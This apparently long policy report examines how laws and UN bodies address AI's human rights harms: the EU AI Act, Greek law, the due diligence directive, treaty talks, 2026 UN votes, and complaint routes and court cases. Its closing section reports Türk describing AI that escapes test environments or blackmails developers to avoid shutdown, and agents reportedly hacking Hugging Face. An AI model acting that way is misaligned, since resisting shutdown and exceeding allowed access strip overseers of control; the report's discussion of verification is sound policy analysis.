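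The Act's largest gap is that it places almost no duties on an organisation that uses an AI product as it was sold, which it classes as a user. A hospital that relies on a diagnostic program it bought is a user, and the city with the welfare tool probably would be too. The vendor would have to document the tool and explain its scores, but the Act would do little to make the city check whom the tool was wrongly flagging.

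Greece, a member of the core group, has the opposite arrangement, as its Law 4961 of 2022 mostly concerns AI in use. A public body may let AI make or support decisions that affect people's rights only if a specific law allows it. Before the system starts operating, the body must carry out an algorithmic impact assessment that covers its purpose, the data it uses, the kind of decisions involved and the risks to the people concerned. The body must also publish basic information about the system. Medium and large private companies must keep a register of the AI they use to profile consumers or evaluate workers.

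The Greek law doesn't cover how developers design their systems, so it wouldn't have caught the flaw in the American hospital software that predicted costs instead of illness. It also doesn't cover the ministry that runs the police. But it may be a better model than the AI Act for legislators in Bangladesh or Guyana. A ministry can follow it without a testing laboratory or a set of European standards, and most of the work is writing an honest assessment. The requirement for a specific law also means the government must defend a system in parliament before using it.

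### Laws that compel company due diligence

AI laws regulate products and their use. Other laws require large companies to look for harm in everything they do, which makes part of the UN Guiding Principles binding. France has had such a law since 2017. It covers French companies with at least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide. Germany followed in 2023 with a supply chain law, which now covers companies with at least 1,000 employees in Germany.

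The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, adopted in 2024, was meant to extend this across the single market. Companies complained about the cost, governments worried about competitiveness, and in February 2026 the EU cut the directive back before it started to apply.

| | 2024 version | After the 2026 changes |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies | More than 1,000 employees and €450 million in worldwide turnover | More than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in worldwide turnover |
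| Non-EU companies | More than €450 million in turnover within the EU | More than €1.5 billion in turnover within the EU |
| First companies must comply | July 2027 | July 2029 |
| Climate transition plan | Required | Dropped |

Member states have until July 2028 to write the directive into national law. They must be able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The EU also dropped its common rule on when victims can sue, so national law governs that instead.

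Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta are far above the new threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic will probably be covered by 2029 too, because a foreign company qualifies on its EU turnover alone. A developer with €40 billion in worldwide revenue could qualify by earning less than 4% of it in the EU. A European developer has to exceed both the turnover and employee thresholds, so the French company Mistral could triple in size and still be exempt. This is a strange result for a human rights law, because the size of a developer's workforce is a poor measure of how many people its model can harm.

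The directive requires the AI developers it covers to look for harm in their own operations, their subsidiaries and their suppliers, including parts of the supply chain that AI laws leave out. In 2023 TIME reported that workers in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour labelling violent and sexual text for OpenAI through a contractor. The AI Act does not address these workers' pay or mental health, but a company under the directive would have to identify such problems and act on them. It would also have to look at its chip suppliers, and potentially at the mines that supply them. The 2026 changes let companies concentrate on where harm is most likely and most severe, which is close to what the Guiding Principles recommend.

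The directive requires much less of developers once they have sold a product. Its "chain of activities" includes companies that distribute, transport or store the product on the developer's behalf, but not customers who use it. Under the Guiding Principles, a developer that sells facial recognition to a police force should ask what the police will do with it, but the directive mostly doesn't require this.

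The AI Act covers what the directive misses when the police force is in the EU, but neither law is likely to help people watched by police elsewhere. EU export controls apply to some surveillance technology, and an exporter that knows its product will be used for internal repression must tell the authorities, but this rule is narrow and covers only a few products. The example of police using imported software to find protesters falls almost exactly into the gap left by these laws.

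### The talks on a business and human rights treaty

A treaty could close that gap by requiring every state to make its companies carry out due diligence. In June 2014 the Council voted 20 to 14, with 13 abstentions, to start talks on one, following a proposal from Ecuador and South Africa. The United States, Japan, South Korea and every EU member on the Council voted against, while China, India and Russia voted in favour. The states then on the Council that later joined in forming the AI core group were also divided, with Algeria voting for the talks, Austria voting against and Kuwait abstaining.

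The working group first met in 2015 and held its eleventh session in October 2025. Under the current draft, states would have to require companies to carry out human rights due diligence, make them legally liable for harm, and let victims sue across borders. The draft doesn't single out AI, but it covers business done by electronic means, which includes a chatbot sold over the internet.

After more than a decade of talks, governments still disagree on basic points such as how far liability should extend along a supply chain and which country's courts should hear a case. The EU has attended the talks without a common negotiating mandate, and now that it has cut back its own directive, it seems very unlikely to press other countries to accept something stronger. China supported a treaty when most of the companies it would restrain were Western, but it may feel differently about one that covers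 Chinese AI developers and their customers abroad.

AI developers have no reason to plan for this treaty yet. Even if states finished the text next year, it would bind only those that ratified it, and the United States almost certainly wouldn't ratify it.

### The vote of 25 November 2026

Seven weeks after the Council adopted resolution 63/15 by consensus, the General Assembly's Second Committee approved the Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The states in favour made up about two-fifths of the UN's 193 members. According to EconoTimes, the UN's press release was headed "Second Committee Approves 13 Resolutions, amid Divisions over AI Governance, International Trade".

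Delegations were split mostly over who should run the discussion, and the draft called for less action by national legislators than the size of that split might suggest. According to EconoTimes, the text would confirm the UN's role in hosting talks between governments on civilian AI for development. It also covers support for the UN's scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI governance.

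The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. In September 2025 an American official had already told the Security Council that the country rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. The administration doesn't want much regulation at home either, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The United States has most of the leading AI developers but no comprehensive federal AI law in which to consider human rights.

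The EU voted the same way for nearly opposite reasons. It accepts regulation and has the strictest AI law in the table. Ireland, speaking for the EU, complained that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the substantive discussions had started. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural, and the United Kingdom pointed to the lack of consensus. Austria and Greece, two of the eight states behind resolution 63/15, are EU members, so they were on the opposite side from many of the developing countries they had worked with in Geneva.

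Those countries were also divided. Cuba wanted developing countries to have a meaningful role in making AI and the rules for it. Mexico voted for the resolution but asked others to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the dialogue. Paraguay voted against it.

The same differences had appeared at the first Global Dialogue, which drew more than 4,200 participants to Geneva in July 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), by three legal scholars, compared the written statements. The statement from the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, didn't mention human rights, dignity or freedom, and neither did those from Japan and Türkiye. The EU, Australia and Uruguay referred explicitly to AI grounded in international human rights law.

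Six of the eight core group states belong to the Group of 77: Algeria, Bangladesh, Egypt, Guyana, Kuwait and Nepal. They led a resolution devoted to human rights three months after their bloc had left human rights out of its own statement. The difference partly reflects the setting, since the Human Rights Council deals almost entirely with human rights, while a statement for more than 130 countries tends to contain only what none of them opposes. The sponsors' membership of the bloc also helps to explain why the requests to legislators are so mild. They needed wording, such as "consider", that both their own bloc and the Europeans would accept.

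The scholars see more chance of agreement on access to AI technology, along with governments' ability to set conditions on that access. Access was the one theme that recurred across the statements. For a country that buys nearly all its AI from abroad, such an agreement may be more useful than another request to consider human rights. A regulator that can test a product, or a ministry that can run an open model itself, has some bargaining power with the seller. Developing these abilities takes money that governments have yet to promise. Zambia abstained on 25 November because nobody had secured the funds for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the next Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

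## Who checks compliance and what remedy victims have

According to La Télé, resolution 63/15 schedules a Council discussion on AI for June 2027 and requires a report from the High Commissioner's office within a year. Neither seems to involve checking what any government has done. The Egyptian account mentions a meeting on capacity-building and a report on its outcome, so the report may be little more than a summary of the discussion.

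### The follow-up and the shortage of money

The discussion will compete with the next world AI summit, which Geneva hosts in the same month, and with the older core group's next resolution on digital technologies, which is due at the same Council session.

The UN's shortage of money could reduce the follow-up further. According to the United Nations transcript, Deputy High Commissioner Awa Dabo told the Council in August 2026 that her office had received only about 80% of its budget for the year and couldn't recruit freely. She said several reports for the September session would arrive late and unedited, and that the office had prepared two others with small online meetings, which often take place in one language and leave people out. The Council had not yet requested the AI report when she spoke, but the same staff will have to write it. A year earlier, the Council had expressed concern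 that the office couldn't deliver some of the work it had requested for 2025 and 2026, according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Concludes Fifty-Ninth Regular Session* (2025).

Critics doubt that the Council can enforce anything on AI. The Next Web pointed out in September that the countries with the largest developers don't have to listen to it. In its *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the Institute for Human Rights and Business asks what leverage anyone has when major AI companies refuse to take part or comply. The submission concerns a different UN process, but the question is at least as hard to answer for a resolution addressed to governments.

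The sponsors say in their defence that they had promised not to create parallel mechanisms. Existing bodies already hear complaints about privacy, discrimination and wrongful arrest, and the involvement of software doesn't put a complaint outside their remit. This position is reasonable if those bodies work.

### Where people can complain

| Body | Who can complain | Against whom | What it can do |
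|---|---|---|---|
| The Council's periodic review | Nobody, but organisations can send information | Every UN member state | Pass on other states' recommendations, which the state may decline |
| The Council's independent experts | Anyone | States and companies | Write to them, and publish the letters and replies |
| The Council's complaint procedure | Victims, and others with reliable knowledge | States | Examine patterns of gross violations in private |
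| UN treaty committees | Victims | States that have accepted the procedure | Find a violation and recommend a remedy |
| Regional human rights courts | Victims, in some regions only through a commission | States that have accepted the court | Give a binding judgment and order compensation |
| National courts | Whoever national law allows | Public bodies and companies | Award damages, stop a practice or cancel a decision |
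| OECD national contact points | Anyone with a legitimate interest | Companies from, or operating in, about 50 countries | Mediate, publish findings and make recommendations |

In the periodic review, governments question each state about its whole human rights record roughly every five years. For example, a campaign group worried about police cameras can persuade a sympathetic delegation to raise them. But the review depends on the state attending, and the United States, home to most of the leading AI developers, didn't appear for its review in November 2025. The civil society groups in ISHR's statement want the Council to hold a dedicated debate on states' refusals to take part.

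The independent experts are the easiest UN route, because a person can write to them without going to court first. But they are short of resources. Each now makes about one country visit a year, and the cuts to reporting and resources affect about a quarter of the experts who work on themes rather than countries. The experts cannot strike down laws themselves, and they have the most influence when somebody else has the power to act. In 2019 Philip Alston, then the expert on extreme poverty, sent a brief to the Dutch court hearing the SyRI case. The judges later struck down the law behind the system.

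The Council's own complaint procedure is of little use to someone with a single grievance, because it deals only with consistent patterns of gross violations. It is also confidential. In 2026 the Council closed a case against Tajikistan without publishing the outcome. Tajikistan was the first country to reach the full Council under the procedure since 2014. The group that screens new complaints couldn't hold its August session because of the budget.

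Treaty committees can decide complaints from individuals. Maharajah Madhewoo objected to Mauritius storing his fingerprints on an identity card, and lost in the country's highest court of appeal. In 2021 the Human Rights Committee found that Mauritius had violated his right to privacy, because the government hadn't shown that it protected the data on the cards against misuse. The committee told Mauritius to review the practice and give him a remedy. Such findings carry authority but don't bind a state as a court judgment does. Egypt, which helped to lead resolution 63/15, hasn't accepted the complaints procedure, and neither have the United States and China.

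Regional courts give binding judgments, but only in Europe, the Americas and Africa. Asia, where more than half of humanity lives, has no such court. States can also ignore binding judgments. The European Court of Human Rights ordered Russia to pay Nikolay Glukhin, the Moscow metro protester, €9,800 in damages. Russia had left the Council of Europe the year before and refuses to carry out judgments the court has issued since then, so he has probably received nothing.

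National courts are the strongest option for most people, and the only one in the table that can order a company to pay. In November 2025 Volker Türk noted that courts in Brazil, Britain, the United States, Thailand and Colombia had recently held that companies can be accountable for human rights abuses, according to UN News (2025). None of his examples was about AI, but courts have heard AI cases too. Ed Bridges of Cardiff challenged the South Wales police after their facial recognition cameras scanned him while he was shopping and again at a protest. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that officers had too much freedom to choose whom to look for and where, and that the force had never properly checked the software for racial or sexual bias. The manufacturer had kept its training data secret, which the judges found understandable but did not accept as an excuse for the police. As often happens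 after a win in such a case, the force rewrote its rules and went back to using the cameras.

Each government that follows the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies must set up an office called a national contact point. Britain's contact point examined a complaint by Privacy International that Gamma International had supplied spyware used against activists from Bahrain. In 2014 it concluded that Gamma had no adequate human rights policy or due diligence, but it couldn't confirm the sale to Bahrain. It recommended improvements but had no power to impose them. The process is cheap for the complainant and may embarrass a company that cares about its reputation, but spyware firms may not care about theirs.

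### Remedy under the Guiding Principles

Principles 25 to 31 set out the remedies that people harmed by a company should have. Under Principle 25, states must take appropriate steps to ensure that people harmed within their territory or jurisdiction can get an effective remedy. This can be an apology, compensation, a fine, a court order to stop the harm, or restoring the person to their position before the harm. If a bank's program wrongly closes a customer's account, she may want it reopened and her record corrected more than she wants money.

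Principles 26 and 27 concern the state's courts and its other complaint bodies, such as ombudsmen and data protection authorities. Under Principle 28, states should also help people reach complaint procedures that the state doesn't run. Under Principle 29, companies should set up or join such a procedure so that they can deal with complaints early, and under Principle 30, industry schemes should do the same. Principle 31 lists the qualities that make a procedure outside the courts effective. For AI, the hardest to achieve is probably that the procedure be equitable, which means that the person complaining has reasonable access to information and advice.

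Meta's Oversight Board is the best-known procedure of this kind. In 2020 Instagram's automated filter removed a Brazilian woman's post about the symptoms of breast cancer because it showed nipples. The company restored the post once the Board took up the case, and in January 2021 the Board ruled that the removal had been wrong. It recommended that Meta tell users when a machine has removed their post and let them appeal to a human. The Board can order Meta to restore a post but not to compensate anyone, and it takes a tiny fraction of the cases people send it.

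### When people don't know that software judged them

In 2020 iTutorGroup, a company that hired online English tutors, immediately rejected an applicant, who then reapplied with a later date of birth and got an interview. The American anti-discrimination agency sued, alleging that the company's software rejected women over 55 and men over 60, and the company settled for $365,000 in 2023. More than 200 other applicants had apparently been rejected without learning why.

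The obvious legal answer is to require disclosure. Since July 2023 New York City has required employers to notify applicants when they use certain automated hiring tools and to publish a yearly bias audit. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audits from 18 and notices from 13. The law covers only tools that largely replace human judgment, and each employer decides whether its tool does, so an employer that posts neither may still be complying. Enforcement was also weak. City officials reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors who reviewed the same companies in 2025 found at least 17. A duty to disclose does little unless someone looks for employers who ignore it, because applicants who don't know they were owed a notice can't complain that it's missing.

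### When people can't show how a system decided

European data protection law entitles a person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. An Austrian woman relied on this after a phone company refused her a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. She won, but the credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet, disclosed very little and the local authorities declined to make it disclose more. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that the agency must explain, in terms she could understand, how it had used her data to reach the result, and that providing a formula isn't enough. If the agency claims a trade secret, a court or regulator must see the material and weigh the agency's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation. The ruling helps future claimants, though few people would pursue a case that long over a phone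 contract.

If the burden of proof shifts to the company, victims can win without an explanation of how its program works. In Bologna, trade unions sued the delivery company Deliveroo over a program that ranked riders by reliability. Riders who cancelled a shift late lost points and then got a worse choice of hours, even if they had been on strike. Under Italian discrimination law, the unions only had to present facts that suggested discrimination, and Deliveroo then had to disprove it. Deliveroo's failure to explain in detail how the ranking worked counted against it, though such secrecy would normally protect a company. In December 2020, Deliveroo lost and had to pay €50,000.

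This has worked well where discrimination law applies, but the EU gave up on extending it to AI in general. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive under which courts could order disclosure about high-risk AI and sometimes presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. It withdrew the proposal in 2025, when it saw no prospect of agreement. A new product liability directive contains similar rules and treats software as a product, but it covers only products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It is also limited to death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so it won't help someone wrongly refused a loan.

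### When several companies in different countries are involved

Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used screening software from Workday, and all of them rejected him. He sued Workday instead of the employers, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. Workday replied that its customers make the hiring decisions. In July 2024 a federal judge in California held that a vendor could be liable as the employers' agent if the employers had handed part of the decision to its software, and in May 2025 she let other applicants over 40 join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates, but both matter because an applicant is unlikely to sue a hundred employers separately.

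Cases that cross borders are harder for victims to pursue. Journalists at El Faro, a news site in El Salvador, found spyware made by the Israeli company NSO on their phones. They sued in California in November 2022, partly because the attacks had used American companies' servers. The trial judge dismissed the case in 2024 as essentially foreign. An appeals court revived it in July 2025, almost three years after the journalists sued, but they still had to argue about where the case belonged.

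In November 2026, the General Assembly's human rights committee voted 167 to 4, with 8 abstentions, for a Norwegian resolution on human rights defenders. It calls for greater accountability from states and technology companies, including for unlawful surveillance and repression across borders, according to ISHR's *UNGA81* (2026). Like resolution 63/15, it does not create a new court where victims can bring claims.

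### Türk's call for red lines and verification

Türk wants governments to act before there are victims. On 7 September 2026 he told the Council that he shared industry insiders' concern that advanced AI "could pose an existential risk to humanity", according to Reuters' *AI could pose ‘existential’ risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns* (2026). He called for red lines and independent verification. He said an AI is "too powerful" if it escapes its test environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off. A spokeswoman cited the July incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the platform Hugging Face, according to The Nightly's *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose ‘existential risk’*.

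A week later he sent a letter to countries and AI developers, as AFP's *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026) reported. He called voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient" and asked the governments that host frontier companies to make them report serious incidents, to verify what their systems can do, and to make human rights due diligence compulsory. He also urged China and the United States to align their rules so that neither gains by having weaker ones.

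No company seems to have published a reply to the letter, but two days before it, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluation of models and more coordination between companies and between governments in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with the essay, according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026). Türk welcomed it but insisted that governments must regulate as well. By November he was describing AI as under the medieval rule of a few technology companies, according to the headline of Euronews' *UN-Menschenrechtschef Türk* (2026).

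The Council also did not take up Türk's main ideas. Shany's summary of resolution 63/15, which the Council adopted three weeks after the letter, mentions neither capability limits nor independent verification. The resolution's sponsors were mostly concerned with access to AI and with harm from its ordinary use. Europe's existing bans don't meet Türk's request either. According to The Next Web, they restrict only how people use AI, not what a system may be capable of.

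Türk's example would make a poor legal rule as it stands, because staged tests may catch a weak model attempting blackmail but miss the same behavior in a far more dangerous one. A ban triggered by bad test results would also punish the developers who test most thoroughly, since they find the most problems.

### What verification would add to due diligence

That last problem is the best argument for independent verification. In human rights due diligence, a company mostly examines itself and chooses which questions to ask. Suppose a developer reports that its model never tried to leave the test environment in 1,000 trials. A regulator applying a due diligence standard would ask whether those trials were reasonable, while a verifier with access to the model would run its own trials, including some the developer hadn't thought of or had preferred not to run.

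Verification could also help governments to trust each other. China and the United States each have a reason to ignore a red line if they suspect the other of crossing it, and companies' reports about themselves won't remove that suspicion. AI inspectors would have a harder job than nuclear inspectors, who can measure uranium, because a developer can copy a model in minutes and a data centre looks much the same from outside whatever its operator is training. Inspectors would need access to computers and records that both countries regard as strategic secrets.

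Verification could confirm that a welfare tool wrongly flags one group more often than another, but it couldn't settle whether the police need to scan a crowd, which is a judgment about necessity and proportionality, and it doesn't compensate anyone. Due diligence covers those questions better, at least in theory, and Türk asked for both due diligence and verification. But published test results would give claimants evidence that they now spend years trying to get. Company secrecy hindered both Bridges and the Austrian phone customer, and an outside report on the software would have helped them more than another promise of transparency.

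According to The Next Web, the industry has resisted independent verification more consistently than Türk's other demands. The support for Amodei's essay suggests this is changing, though agreeing to outside evaluation is much easier for a company that can choose the evaluator and the terms. Türk's office has neither the staff nor the authority to do the verification itself. In September 2025, more than 200 public figures, including ten Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on binding red lines and a body to enforce them. With less than a month left, governments haven't agreed on either.
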